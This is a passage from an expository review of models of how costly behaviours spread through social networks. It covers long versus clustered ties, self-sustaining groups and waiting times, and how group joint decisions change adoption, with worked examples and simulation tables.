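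Overlap thus works against cooperation in the dinner-party game, although it spread adoption along the row of groups of five. Adoption was permanent in that example, but people in the dinner-party game can stop paying, so shared members can spread failure as well as success. The effect of overlap also depends on the kind of shared benefit. *Evolutionary game on any hypergraph* (2024) finds that overlap makes cooperation easier in public-goods games, where each contribution adds to what the group receives.

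Building groups from contacts also limits what the simulations can test. *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions* (2026) points out that a network of pairs doesn't define groups unambiguously. In Mikkelsen and Bach's regular networks, someone with four contacts always belongs to five groups of five, and someone with six contacts to seven groups of seven. Simulations on these networks therefore can't separate the effect of joining more groups from the effect of being in larger ones.

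## Do ties between distant groups speed the spread or slow it?

A long tie joins two people who share no contacts and would otherwise be many steps apart, such as a villager and a cousin in the city, while a short tie joins people who have contacts in common. Granovetter (1973) argued that "whatever is to be diffused" travels further through weak ties, which tend to be long. Close friends share friends, so they mostly repeat a rumour to people who have already heard it.

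Ties between distant groups speed the spread of news, which one person can pass on. A costly behaviour usually needs several adopters to persuade the next person. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, concluded that long ties can slow or stop the spread of such behaviour. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, proved that long ties speed it up. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what people do when they see only one adopter and whether adopters change their minds.

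### Wide bridges

Suppose 1,000 people stand in a ring and each knows the two nearest people on either side. With the running example's threshold of 0.4, a person adopts once two of their four contacts have. If two neighbours adopt first, the behaviour spreads by one person in each direction every period, and everyone has adopted after 499 periods.

If we move one end of a tie to someone on the far side of the ring, news travels faster, but the behaviour can't spread through the new tie because the person at the far end sees only one adopter. Removing the short tie also leaves a gap. When the behaviour reaches the gap, the next person sees one adopter instead of two, so it has to reach that person from the other direction around the ring. If there is a second gap elsewhere, the people between the two gaps usually never adopt the behaviour.

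Centola and Macy call the number of ties between two neighbourhoods the width of the bridge. On the ring, if people need two adopting contacts, a bridge needs three ties to carry the behaviour. Two ties bring one distant person to the threshold, and the third reaches that person's neighbour, who then also has two adopting contacts. If people need *a* adopting contacts, the bridge needs a(a + 1)/2 ties, which is six when *a* is three and ten when *a* is four. In a large population, random ties rarely form even a three-tie bridge.

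A network can lose short ties without blocking the behaviour if it has more of them than the behaviour needs to spread. When everyone on the ring has four contacts, the bridge from each neighbourhood to the next has three ties, all of them necessary. When everyone has ten contacts, the bridge has fifteen ties. If people adopt once four of their ten contacts have, the behaviour needs ten of those ties to cross, so up to five can become long ties without blocking it.

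Centola and Macy simulated the effect on grids of 40,000 people with eight contacts each and 240,000 people with 48. When people needed two or more adopting contacts, moving a few ties made no difference. Moving more of them sped up the spread if the threshold was low, but beyond a certain point further moves slowed it and then stopped it. The stop was abrupt. With eight contacts and two adopters needed, the behaviour went from spreading in nearly every trial to spreading in almost none when about 10% of ties were random. In a network where a few people had very many contacts, 0.1% was enough. At higher thresholds, random ties never helped. (The running example's threshold of 0.4 is just too high for either grid, even with every short tie in place.)

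In *Complex contagions*, Centola applies the same idea to social distance. Two people who know each other may still be nine steps apart for a behaviour that needs a wide bridge at every step.

### Adopting after seeing only one adopter

Eckles and colleagues start from the same ring of people with four contacts. They keep each person's ties to their two immediate neighbours and replace the other ties with random ones, so people still average four contacts. Someone next to the adopters now usually has only one adopting contact, and if people followed their thresholds exactly, the behaviour would stop spreading almost at once. But a person with one adopting contact still adopts with a small probability, p₁, in each period. Two adopting contacts are always enough, and adoption is permanent.

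The behaviour first spreads slowly along the ring through these rare early adoptions. With p₁ at 5%, a run of adopters grows by about one person every ten periods, so it takes about 1,000 periods to reach 100 people. Together, those 100 people have about 200 random ties. In a population of 10,000, about two people outside the run will, by chance, each be linked to it by two of those ties. They adopt, and each can start a new run elsewhere. All the runs then grow at the same time, and their random ties start more runs. Early adoption along the random ties would speed this up, but the proof doesn't rely on it.

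The theorem shows that on the original ring, the behaviour takes at least n/4 periods to reach all n people, even if everyone with one adopting contact adopts immediately. On the network with long ties, this time grows only slightly faster than √n/p₁. In a large enough population, long ties therefore speed up the spread whenever p₁ is well above 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 people and 0.1% for a million.

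This result applies to populations that grow without limit. The bound also includes an extra factor, about 28 for a million people, so we can't tell from the theorem alone what happens in a town. In simulations reported in a 2019 draft, Eckles and colleagues found that spread was faster with long ties in a population of 1,000 once p₁ exceeded 0.74%.

Behaviours that need more reinforcement also need more early adoption. In a population of a million, p₁ has to be well above 1% if people normally need three adopting contacts, and well above 3% if they need four. This is hard to achieve for a costly behaviour, because early adoption has to be most common where early adopters lose the most. In the running example, someone who adopts when one of four contacts has adopted loses 0.15 per period, and with one of ten the loss is 0.3.

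Long ties hinder spread in Centola and Macy's model because they replace short ones. Eckles and colleagues show that adding random ties to an intact ring of n people cuts the time to reach everyone from the order of n to about n^(2/3), even if nobody adopts early. This assumes that people need a fixed number of adopting contacts. If they instead need a fixed share, such as 0.4, a person who goes from four contacts to six needs three adopters instead of two, so extra ties to non-adopters can still hinder adoption.

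Having a few long ties can also slow the spread compared with having none. In the 2019 draft's model, people can adopt early only through ties along the ring. Moving far fewer than √n ties then slows the spread, because it leaves gaps in the ring and creates too few long ties for two of them to reach the same distant person. The slowdown didn't appear in simulations where people could adopt early through any tie.

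Eckles and colleagues then simulated the spread on several hundred real networks, drawn from villages in China, India and Uganda and from Facebook friendships at US colleges. The behaviour started with two people who knew each other, two adopting contacts were enough to persuade anyone, and p₁ was 5%. Making 10% of the ties random shortened the average time to reach 90% of people in all five sets of networks. Adding random ties also sped up the spread more than adding ties between people with contacts in common. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more random ties helped more than adding 25% more short ones. The direction of the effect was the same when p₁ was 0.1%, when people needed up to five adopting contacts, and when they needed half of their contacts to adopt. These tests show that the result doesn't depend on an artificial ring, but because the behaviour was simulated, they don't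 measure how often people adopt a costly behaviour early.

Long ties may also help one group much more than another. Suppose two people in East both know Maria in West, and everyone needs two adopting contacts. If East adopts, Maria sees two adopters and follows. If West adopts, each of her two contacts sees only Maria and doesn't adopt. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (Tschofenig and Guilbeault, 2025) finds that most long ties able to carry a behaviour that needs reinforcement work mainly in one direction, even though every tie in the model runs both ways. The imbalance grows as people need more reinforcement, and persists when some people adopt below their threshold.

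### Reach against reinforcement

*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* examines cases between these two positions by varying two probabilities. Each exposure to an adopter persuades a person with probability p₁ until that person has met a set number of different adopters, and with probability p₂ after that. In Centola and Macy's basic model, p₁ is 0 and p₂ is 1. Eckles and colleagues mostly keep p₂ at 1 and raise p₁ a little.

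Suppose three neighbours have adopted a behaviour and everyone has six contacts. On a random network, the three are in touch with 14 other people, nearly all of whom see only one adopter. On a ring where people know their nearest neighbours, the three are in touch with only six others, but four of those six see at least two adopters. Random ties reach more people but provide less reinforcement than clustered ties.

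Adopters in this model influence their contacts for only T periods. On a random network where everyone has k contacts, an adopter has k − 1 left to persuade, and the behaviour keeps going if at least one of them adopts on average. This requires

p₁ > 1 − (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(1/T).

A random network in which each person has ten contacts can sustain the behaviour only if p₁ exceeds 11% when adopters are influential for one period, or 2.3% when they are influential for five. This is true however large p₂ is. A clustered network may still sustain the behaviour when p₁ is below these thresholds.

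The simulations covered all combinations in which p₂ was at least as large as p₁. Clustered networks reached at least 5% more of the population than random networks in at most 22% of these combinations. The share was highest when each person had ten contacts, adopters were influential for one period, and reinforcement required two adopters. In the other combinations, random networks reached more people, both kinds reached nearly everyone but random networks did so sooner, or the behaviour hardly spread on either. Clustering lost much of its advantage when adopters stayed influential for longer or when reinforcement required more adopters. If adopters stayed influential indefinitely, clustered networks did better only when p₁ was almost zero.

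The 22% is a share of possible pairs of probabilities, and real behaviours may not be spread evenly across those pairs. Clustered networks did better only where p₂ was at least 1.9 times p₁, and the study argues that measured ratios are rarely that high. Eckles and colleagues also cite five studies in which one more adopting contact multiplied the adoption rate by less than five. But those studies looked at sharing links, repeating hashtags, installing a phone application, joining Facebook and registering with a health forum, none of which is very costly. Someone who strikes after seeing one colleague strike risks their job, so p₁ is probably much closer to zero for strikes than for hashtags. Clustering could therefore matter for many of the most costly behaviours, even though it helps for only a small share of the possible pairs.

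### Self-sustaining groups

In the models so far, somebody has the behaviour at the start. It can also arise by chance in a population where nobody has it, if people occasionally choose the option that benefits them less. The waiting time is the expected time before the population switches from the old behaviour to the new one.

*The Dynamics of Social Innovation* (Young 2010) models people who reconsider their behaviour about once per period. They usually choose whichever behaviour benefits them more given their contacts' current choices, and they make a mistake less often the more they would lose by it. Adopters can go back to the old behaviour in the same way, so Young counts the new one as established only when a large share of people, such as 99%, have adopted it and adoption is very likely to stay at that level.

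Young proves that if everyone belongs to a self-sustaining group of limited size, the waiting time has an upper limit that does not depend on the size of the population. When mistakes are rare, members of such a group would follow the new behaviour nearly all the time, even if everyone outside kept to the old one.

Counting ties shows which groups qualify. In the running example, a matched pair gets 0.6 each from the new behaviour and 0.4 each from the old. When a whole group switches, both people on each internal tie gain 0.2, and both people on each tie to an outsider lose 0.4. The group therefore needs more than twice as many internal ties as outside ties, and every part of it has to pass a similar test. A group of six in which everyone is tied to every other member and has one outside contact qualifies, because it has fifteen internal ties and six outside ones. A group of five with the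 same pattern has ten internal ties and five outside ones, which puts it exactly at the threshold.

A few mistakes at about the same time are enough to start the behaviour in a group of six. Every group has its own chance of this in every period, so adding groups doesn't lengthen the wait. By Morris's argument, a network of such groups keeps out any behaviour that has a threshold above one-sixth and must enter each group from outside. If the new behaviour can start inside a group, the lack of outside ties protects it from the old one. The same groups can therefore block a behaviour in a model without mistakes but speed up its spread once mistakes are allowed.

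The wait for widespread adoption can be short. In Young's simulations of rings and grids, where everyone had four contacts and the threshold was one-third, 99% of people had adopted in under 25 periods on average. Someone whose contacts all kept the old behaviour would take about 54 periods to try the new one, but most people switched because their contacts already had.

A behaviour can spread quickly even if some people belong to no self-sustaining group, as long as it can reach them from such groups. Young compares two networks in which a hub has many contacts and everyone else has four. If everyone except the hub belongs to a tight group of four, adoption reaches 99% in under 25 periods on average at a threshold of 3/8, whatever the population size. If the ties branch like a tree instead, the waiting time grows without limit as the population grows.

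Mistakes have to be neither too rare nor too common. If they are very rare, hardly anyone tries the new behaviour, and if they are very common, people can't stay coordinated on it. The size of the improvement also matters a great deal. On the grid, a slightly better behaviour took many thousands of periods to become established, while one worth more than twice as much as the old took fewer than 20. Young concludes that a series of small reforms may take much longer than a single large one that achieves the same improvement. (The wait may also change if members of a group can agree to switch together, which is the subject of the next section.)

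### Grids and random networks

A large group on a grid has few outside ties for its size. If everyone has four contacts, a square of 36 people has 60 internal ties and 24 outside ones, so it is self-sustaining in the running example. On a random network where everyone also has four contacts, a connected group of 36 typically has 35 internal ties and 74 outside ones, because the ties rarely form loops. As a group grows, its ratio of internal to outside ties keeps rising on the grid but stays low on the random network.

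*Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (Montanari and Saberi, 2008) proves that the pattern of ties greatly affects how long a behaviour takes to spread. On random networks, the time can grow exponentially with the population, which means that doubling the population roughly squares the wait. The time does not grow exponentially on networks that can be laid out in a few dimensions, such as along a line or on a map, if ties link only people who are close together and there is a limit on how many people are crowded into any area.

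The grid shows how the fast case works. Without mistakes, a behaviour with a threshold of 0.4 can't spread across it. But if one person beside a straight front of adopters switches by mistake, each of their neighbours along the front now has two adopters among four contacts and switches too, and soon the whole row has adopted. Mistakes also shrink the block of adopters, but once the block is large enough, it tends to grow faster than it shrinks. The size needed doesn't depend on the size of the population. Physicists call this process nucleation, and crystals form the same way.

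On a random network, no small group can keep the behaviour long enough to grow like this. A fixed share of the whole population has to switch by chance before the rest will follow, which becomes exponentially less likely as the population grows. In the running example, this applies to random networks where everyone has at least three contacts. It doesn't apply if one adopting contact is enough to persuade anyone. In that case, Young proves that the waiting time has an upper limit on any network where everyone has at least one contact and no more than a set number.

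On networks that combine a grid with long ties, the behaviour can spread quickly or slowly, depending on how the likelihood of a long tie changes with distance. If long ties are about as likely to reach distant people as near ones, the wait can be exponential, as on a random network. If their likelihood falls steeply enough with distance, Montanari and Saberi find that the behaviour spreads through most of the network much as it does on a grid, but small, highly connected groups delay the final stage.

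Montanari and Saberi study the limit as mistakes become vanishingly rare, where the wait is very long even on a favourable network, whereas Young's upper bound on the waiting time holds at any fixed rate of mistakes that is low enough. Both results apply to populations that start without adopters. With enough early adopters who keep up the behaviour, a campaign doesn't have to wait for chance adoptions, even on a random network.

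### Why permanent adoption changes the advice

When people sometimes adopt by chance, long ties help a behaviour spread in Eckles and colleagues' model but hinder it in Montanari and Saberi's, because only the second model lets adopters drop the behaviour. In the ring with random ties, the person at the end of a run of adopters usually has one adopting contact out of four. If adoption is permanent, the run can only grow. If people reconsider in every period and have a threshold of 0.4, that person has too few adopting contacts and almost certainly drops the behaviour, so the run shrinks much faster than rare chance adoptions can extend it.

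Centola and Macy tested thresholds with an element of chance, and random ties still slowed the spread and eventually stopped it. People in that test reconsidered from scratch each time, so early adopters often gave up soon afterwards. Eckles and colleagues let adopters give up with a small probability in each period and prove that long ties still help if that probability is far below 1/√n, where n is the population size. In a population of 10,000, adopters would have to keep the behaviour for much longer than 100 periods on average. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so long ties may also help when people give up somewhat sooner.

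According to these models, introducing people from distant groups to one another works better for spreading a behaviour that is hard to undo, such as buying solar panels, while building up groups whose members can keep each other going works better for one that people reconsider every week, such as attending meetings.

Switching costs complicate the choice because they make adoption last but discourage the early adoptions on which long ties depend. In the earlier example, with a switching cost of 0.15 per period, adopters stay as long as at least 25% of their contacts have adopted, so the person at the end of the run no longer gives up. But the threshold for adopting rises to 0.55, or three contacts out of four, and adopting after seeing only one adopter brings a larger loss.

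### The fastest structure depends on the start

When early adopters are numerous and adoption is permanent, the arrangement of ties that spreads a behaviour fastest depends on the number of early adopters. In *Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion*, Peng, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated two equal groups totalling 100,000 people, with an average of ten contacts per person and a threshold of 0.35. They put all the early adopters in one group and measured speed as the number of people who adopted after the start, divided by the time until adoption stopped.

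With 10% of the population as early adopters, the behaviour again reached everyone only in a middle range of μ, the share of ties that link the two groups. It did so fastest when μ was 0.17, although neither group spread the behaviour as fast as it could have at that value. At 0.13, the behaviour barely began to spread in group B until everyone in group A had adopted it. At 0.21, the two groups finished almost together, but both took longer because A had too few internal ties.

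With 20% as early adopters, the behaviour spread fastest when μ was 0.5, meaning the population was not divided into groups. Ties to B no longer kept A from tipping, and each additional tie helped B follow sooner. The more early adopters there were, the less divided the population had to be for the fastest spread. The same tendency appeared in other networks, including one of 81,306 Twitter users, where the early adopters were scattered at random.

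Whether ties speed the spread also depends on the campaign's target. With 10% as early adopters, the behaviour reached 15% of the population fastest when there were no ties between the groups, because A alone had enough people to meet the target. A petition that needs a fixed number of signatures by a deadline may therefore do best inside one close community, even if starting there would be a poor way to reach everyone.

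## What changes when members of a group can switch together?

In the models so far, people adopt one at a time, in response to what their contacts have already done. But friends often agree to move to a new messaging app together, and English villagers in the 1830s met in beer houses and agreed to join a protest the next day. A joint decision like this can let a group switch even when nobody wants to go first.

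In the groups of five described earlier, each member has one contact outside the group. When members decide separately, a behaviour with a threshold above 20% cannot spread into such a group. If four members can agree to switch together, the group adopts the behaviour in the running example, which has a 40% threshold, even if no outside contact has adopted it. Anyone who adopts alone loses 0.4 per period, but when four adopt together, each has three adopters among five contacts and gains 0.2. The fifth member then sees four adopters and follows, after which everyone gains 0.4. The agreement needs no enforcement because anyone who left it would be worse off, whereas in Schelling's free-rider case each member of the coalition gains by leaving.

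### A network and a list

*The Architecture of Social Networks and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Reich, 2026) adds joint decisions to Morris's model. A society consists of a network, whose ties can have different weights, and a list of the sets of people who can decide together. Everyone can also decide alone, and if a set is on the list, so is every smaller set within it. Otherwise, any set can be on the list, even one whose members have no ties to one another.

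Nobody has the behaviour at the start. In each period, people follow the threshold rule as before, with their contacts counted by weight. A set on the list adopts if doing so would put every member above the threshold, counting earlier adopters and the other members of the set. If the list contains only single people, nobody ever adopts. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (2016) likewise finds that coordination mechanisms can start widespread adoption without a campaign having to choose early adopters.

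Reich illustrates the model with eight people in two circles of four. In Network A, each person has a tie to everyone else in their circle and one tie to the other circle, all of equal weight. Network B halves the weight of the ties between persons 1 and 3 and between persons 5 and 7, and adds half-weight ties between the circles, from 1 to 5 and from 3 to 7. Persons 1, 3, 5 and 7 now have 5/8 of their tie weight inside their own circle instead of 3/4. In both networks, persons 1 to 4 can decide together, while persons 5 to 8 can only decide alone.

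At a threshold of 3/10, persons 1 to 4 adopt together in both networks. In Network A, the behaviour stops there, because everyone in the other circle sees only 1/4 adoption. In Network B, persons 5 and 7 see 3/8 and adopt in the second period. Persons 6 and 8 then see 3/4 and adopt in the third.

At a threshold of 7/10, persons 1 to 4 still adopt together in Network A, because each has 3/4 of their ties in the circle. The behaviour again spreads no further. In Network B, persons 1 and 3 would have only 5/8 adoption among their contacts even if the whole circle adopted, so they refuse and nobody adopts.

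The same arithmetic gives the final number of adopters at every threshold:

| Threshold | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | 8 | 8 |
| From 1/4 to just under 3/8 | 4 | 8 |
| From 3/8 to just under 5/8 | 4 | 4 |
| From 5/8 to just under 3/4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3/4 or more | 0 | 0 |

The running example's threshold of 0.4 falls in the range where the two networks do equally well. If persons 5 and 6 could also decide together, everyone would adopt at 0.4 in either network. In Network A, each of them would count their partner and one adopter in the other circle, which is two of their four contacts, and persons 7 and 8 would then adopt too.

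### Which sets never adopt

Without joint decisions, a group keeps a behaviour out if each member has at least a fraction 1 − q of their contacts inside it. Under Reich's condition for joint decisions, a group stays out if every set on the list that lies within it has at least one member with a fraction 1 − q or more of their contacts in the rest of the group. That member would refuse to adopt with the others in the set even if everyone outside the group had already adopted. Reich proves that members of such a group never adopt and that everyone else eventually does.

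Persons 5 to 8 in Network A form such a group at a threshold of 3/10. Each has 3/4 of their contacts among the other three, which is more than the required 7/10. If persons 5 and 6 could decide together, each would have only half of their contacts in the rest of the group, persons 7 and 8, and the group could no longer hold out. Discussing an earlier version of Reich's work, Langtry and colleagues say that the cohesiveness of a set of coordinated groups matters, rather than that of a set of individuals.

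The condition also shows how the behaviour could enter West. Once everyone in East has adopted, 10% of each West member's contacts are adopters, and each member needs more than 40%. A circle of friends in West would therefore gain by adopting together if each had more than 30% of their contacts in the circle. If East hadn't adopted, that share would have to be more than 40%.

Joint decisions also remove Morris's limit, under which a behaviour can take over from a small start only if its threshold is no higher than one half. If every group of five can agree to switch together, everyone adopts at any threshold below 80%, and the behaviour doesn't have to pass from one group to another.

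*The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks* (Reich, 2016), which presents an earlier version of the model, shows how joint decisions can complete a cascade that early adopters began. Nine farmers consider a new crop, and each needs more than two-thirds of their contacts to grow it before switching. Three early adopters bring in two others, but the remaining four learn mostly from one another and keep the old crop. If farmers who all know one another can agree to switch together, three of those four do so, and the last one follows.

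Adding sets to the list never reduces the final number of adopters in Reich's model, because it gives a group more ways to start and removes none of the existing ones.

### When inward-looking ties help

Reich's main theorem compares networks with the same people and the same list. For any two networks that the theorem can rank, there is a cutoff threshold. The less inward-looking network has at least as many adopters when the threshold is below the cutoff, and the more inward-looking network does when the threshold is at or above it. In the example, any cutoff from 3/8 to 5/8 fits.

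A low-threshold behaviour can pass from person to person once somebody has started it, so ties that lead out of the group help it spread. A high-threshold behaviour rarely spreads this way, because a few contacts who have adopted it aren't enough to persuade anyone. It depends on people agreeing to adopt together, which benefits them only if they deal mostly with one another. Close ties therefore make an agreement more rewarding if people can reach one, but the theorem doesn't assume that such ties make agreement easier.

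To rank two networks, Reich compares how people's ties are spread over smaller and larger sets. In Network A, person 3 has a larger share of ties in the narrow set, the first circle, than in Network B (3/4 instead of 5/8). Person 5 has a smaller share of ties to that circle (1/4 instead of 3/8), and is therefore less tied to the wider set formed by adding person 5 to the circle. Reich calls this combination a local increase in insularity. A network is less insular than another if it contains no such increase relative to it.

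Under this definition, the lead in adopters can switch from one network to the other only once as the threshold changes, and only in one direction. Suppose the less inward-looking network had more adopters at a threshold of 0.6 but fewer at 0.4. It would have to contain someone whose share of ties in some set was above 0.6 but lower in the other network, and someone whose share of ties in a larger set was 0.4 or less but higher in the other network. That would be a local increase in insularity, which the definition rules out.

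Many pairs of networks can't be ranked by how inward-looking they are. Suppose two circles of four start with no ties between them. Adding a tie between person 3 in one circle and person 5 in the other makes the network less inward-looking. But if person 4 also loses the ties to persons 1 and 2, person 1 accounts for half of person 2's ties instead of a third. The network is then less inward-looking in one part and more so in another, so the theorem gives no prediction. Real communities may often change in both ways at once, for instance when a village gains contacts in the city and splits into factions.

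The theorem still holds if people's thresholds differ slightly, but can fail if they differ a lot. A behaviour may then need both outward ties to reach people who are easily persuaded and inward ties to reach those who are reluctant.

Reich suggests that a firm whose product has a high threshold should start in inward-looking communities, and notes that Facebook first opened to students at certain universities. Figures in the 2016 version are consistent with this. In 2013, 78% of smartphone users in Mexico used instant messaging, compared with 23% in the United States, where researchers describe communities as less tightly knit. The price of ordinary text messages could also explain the difference, so the comparison is only suggestive. The theorem is not enough to determine where a campaign should encourage joint decisions, because inward-looking groups gain more from them but their adoption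 does less to bring in anyone else.

### When adopters agree to go back

People who can agree to adopt a behaviour together can also agree to abandon it. Newton and Angus (2013), in *Coalitions, tipping points and the speed of evolution*, study how this affects how long a whole population takes to move to a better behaviour that nobody has adopted at the start. Each person gains by matching their contacts, and gains more when they match on the new behaviour. In each period, one person or one small set of connected people reconsiders, and they make only changes that leave none of them worse off. However, each person who reconsiders has a small chance of making an error and choosing at random.

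On a grid where everyone has four contacts and the threshold is 0.45, each match is worth 0.55 on the new behaviour and 0.45 on the old. If two people at opposite corners of a two-by-two square adopt by mistake, the other two corners each have two adopters among their four contacts, so they adopt as well. Each of the four now gets 1.1 from two matches and would get only 0.9 by going back alone. If people decide alone, the square therefore survives, and further single errors are enough to enlarge it.

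If two neighbours in the square can switch back to the old behaviour together, each then has three contacts who also use it and gets 1.35, so they switch. This leaves the other two with only one adopting contact each, and they switch back too. The new behaviour now needs three errors along a diagonal, which produce a block of nine. With an error rate of 1%, needing a third error makes the wait roughly a hundred times longer.

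The block of nine survives because the person in the middle has no contacts outside it and so can't gain by going back, either alone or with others. The four people beside the middle each have only one contact outside the block, and they would lose by going back while the middle person stays. The people at the corners then stay because their neighbours in the block do. In an earlier draft, Newton and Angus (2013) describe people like the one in the middle as easily "isolated" from the old behaviour. If a network contains people whose few contacts can all adopt early on, a new behaviour can become securely established around them.

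Newton and Angus define such a foothold for any network as a set of people in which some have no outside contacts and everyone else has at least as many contacts further in as outside. Only a group that contains such a foothold is safe from members going back to the old behaviour together at every payoff advantage and every size of joint decision. A group of five in which everyone has one outside contact doesn't qualify. At a threshold of 0.45, each member gets 2.2 from four matches on the new behaviour but would get 2.25 if all five went back. At 0.4, each gets 2.4 from the new behaviour and would get 2.0 from going back, so they stay.

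On the grid, the effect of joint decisions depends on how much better the new behaviour is. The table shows how many errors have to coincide before the new behaviour can take hold.

| Value of the new behaviour relative to the old | Threshold | Deciding alone | Up to four deciding together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 times | 0.5 to 0.4 | 2 errors | 3 errors |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 0.4 to 1/3 | 2 errors | 2 errors |
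| 2 to 3 times | 1/3 to 1/4 | 2 errors | None |

The delay ends when the new behaviour is worth 1.5 times as much as the old, which is the running example's ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. At that point, two neighbours in the small square get 1.2 whether they keep the new behaviour or return to the old one together. If the new behaviour is worth even slightly more, pairs just outside the square gain by joining together, so the square grows without further errors and joint decisions can help the spread instead of hindering it. Once the new behaviour is worth twice as much as the old, any four people in a square gain by adopting it together, without anyone making a mistake first.

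Joint decisions can delay change only if adoption can stall after some people, but not all, have switched. It can't stall this way on a ring where everyone knows the same number of neighbours on each side, or in a population where everyone deals with everyone else. Newton and Angus (2015) report in the published version that an earlier conjecture, that joint decisions speed up change, therefore holds in a fully mixed population but not in networks generally. If large enough groups can decide together, change comes sooner on any network, because the whole population could agree to switch.

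A single tight group can change the result for an entire network. Newton and Angus connect a group of ten people who all know one another to a grid, and make the new behaviour only slightly better than the old. If people decide alone, those ten are the hardest to win over, because four of them have to adopt by mistake before the rest will switch. If up to nine people can decide together, one mistake is enough for the other nine to join. The behaviour then spreads from the group to the grid, and the longest wait is for two mistakes instead of four.

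### Waiting times on real networks

Newton and Angus also simulated the process on five recorded networks: a university karate club, a Zambian tailor shop, a set of Facebook friends, scientists who co-wrote papers, and Papuan households that exchanged gifts of taro. The table gives the average number of periods before nearly everyone had adopted, first when people decided alone and then when up to four could decide together.

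| Network | Threshold 0.48 | Threshold 0.38 | Threshold 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club, 34 people | 56,000 / over 182,000 | 14,800 / 15,000 | 4,700 / 470 |
| Tailor shop, 39 people | Over 87,000 / over 200,000 | 2,600 / 28,700 | 980 / 1,800 |
| Facebook friends, 95 people | 445,000 / over 1,490,000 | 6,700 / 24,200 | 3,000 / 1,600 |
| Co-authors, 379 people | 42,000 / 38,000 | 16,900 / 6,000 | 8,000 / 1,900 |
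| Taro exchange, 22 households | Over 182,000 / 30,000 | 28,300 / 440 | 930 / 160 |

At a threshold of 0.48, where the new behaviour is worth only 1.1 times as much as the old, joint decisions lengthened the wait in the karate club, the tailor shop and the Facebook network. At 0.38, close to the running example, they made the wait about eleven times as long in the tailor shop but shortened it by a factor of more than sixty in the taro exchange. At 0.25, they shortened the wait in all five networks.

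The error rate was 1% for the karate club and the taro exchange and 10% for the others, so waits can't be compared between networks. Newton and Angus caution that differences in waits clearly reflect the number of errors needed only when they are about tenfold or larger. Smaller differences can arise because several people move in a single period, or because the right person gets fewer chances to move alone.

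The delay comes from the early stage, when there are few adopters. In another simulation on the grid with a threshold of 0.48, each person had a one-half chance of starting with the new behaviour. Full adoption took about 2,200 periods when people decided alone and 1,000 when up to eight could decide together. People agreeing to go back is therefore less of a risk for a campaign with many early adopters. On large random networks, however, joint decisions by small groups don't remove the very long waits that Montanari and Saberi found.

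### Why the two models differ

Reich counts how many people eventually adopt, while Newton and Angus measure how long the population takes. Joint decisions can affect these two outcomes differently. Newton and Angus find that letting larger groups decide together never removes a starting point from which everyone could adopt without errors, and may add new ones. But a population that could reach full adoption may also return to the old behaviour, and joint decisions can make that return more likely.

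The difference depends more on the value of the old behaviour than on whether adoption is permanent. Reich's process has no way back, but it ends with the same adopters as a version that lets people return. In Reich's model, the old behaviour has the same value whatever other people do, so an adopter above the threshold has nothing to gain by going back with friends. In Newton and Angus's model, each friend who goes back makes the old behaviour more valuable. Newton and Angus confirm this explanation by showing that joint decisions never cause a delay when the old behaviour has a fixed value.

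The delay also occurs only if some people adopted when doing so didn't benefit them. Suppose instead that everyone in a set of adopters benefited from adopting at the time, and that they now consider switching back together. The first of them adopted before the others in the set, and at least as many people outside the set have adopted now as had then. That person would therefore lose by switching back, even with the rest of the set, so the set can't agree to do it. In Newton and Angus's model, the first adopters adopt by mistake and have no such reason to stay. People whom a campaign paid to adopt could be in the same position once the payments end.

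The type of running cost matters for joint decisions, although it made no difference for people who decide alone. The cost can be money or effort, or it can be lost compatibility with those who keep the old behaviour. In the running example, four people in a group of five gain by adopting together if the cost is money. If it is lost compatibility, they refuse, because each starts with 0.4 from matching everyone on the old behaviour and would get only 0.36 from matching three of five contacts on the new one. All five would agree to switch together, because each would then get 0.48. Starting from no adoption, members need more than two-thirds of their contacts to switch with them when the cost is lost compatibility, compared with more than 40% when it is money or effort.

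Reich assumes a fixed payoff for people who don't adopt the new behaviour. This suits a protest better than a messaging app, one of Reich's own examples. Staying at home is worth about the same to someone regardless of who else does it, but an old app is worth more if friends return to it.

Even with a fixed payoff, joint decisions may leave a population permanently divided. Newton and Angus consider groups in which everyone knows every other member and one outsider. Suppose the benefit is 1, the running cost is 0.75 and up to eight people can decide together. When errors are rare, groups of nine or ten have the new behaviour nearly all the time, and groups of eighteen or more have the old one. The large groups can't agree as a whole, and with a threshold above one half, errors bring back the old behaviour more easily than they establish the new one. A group of five adopts the new behaviour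 even if its outside contacts don't, because 80% of each member's contacts are inside the group. In a group of three, only 67% are inside, so its members keep the old behaviour if any of their outside contacts do.

In *Agency, potential and contagion*, Newton and Sercombe (2020) compare joint decisions with individual incentives as ways for a behaviour to spread. They relate joint decisions to Morris's measure of cohesion, and individual incentives to the self-sustaining groups in Young's model.

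### Finding enough willing people

Reich takes the list of possible joint decisions as given. Centola (2013), in *Homophily, networks, and critical mass*, asks whether people willing to act together can find one another. The behaviour is contributing to something the whole population shares, such as a campaign for a new law. Each early contribution adds more than the one before. People value the result differently, but all give up the same amount to contribute.

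In the main example, none of 1,000 people would contribute alone. If they can form groups of eight, ten people become willing to contribute provided that seven others do. Each of those ten would gain more than they lose by making the eighth contribution, so they have no reason to let the other seven do the work. Centola assumes that a group acts only if every member is willing. Once one group of eight has contributed, further contributions are worth more, and others join on their own. Not everyone ends up contributing, because returns eventually diminish.

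The size of the group needed depends on how much value the result loses as more people share it. In a population of 20,000, about half would have to agree to act together if the value were fully divided among the people sharing it, as the chance of winning a raffle is divided among the tickets. If the loss is somewhat smaller, the group needed falls to about 19% or 7%. If the result keeps much of its value however many people share it, 8 to 25 people are enough.

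Willing people also have to know one another. Centola placed 1,000 people on a grid, gave each 24 contacts and let them form groups only with those contacts. When people's interest in the cause was unrelated to that of their contacts, groups larger than two never formed. When contacts had very similar levels of interest, groups of eight formed in more than 80% of trials. When random ties replaced the grid's ties, groups of eight almost never formed, because willing people had too few contacts in common. Pairs formed about as often as on the grid, since each person needed only one willing partner.

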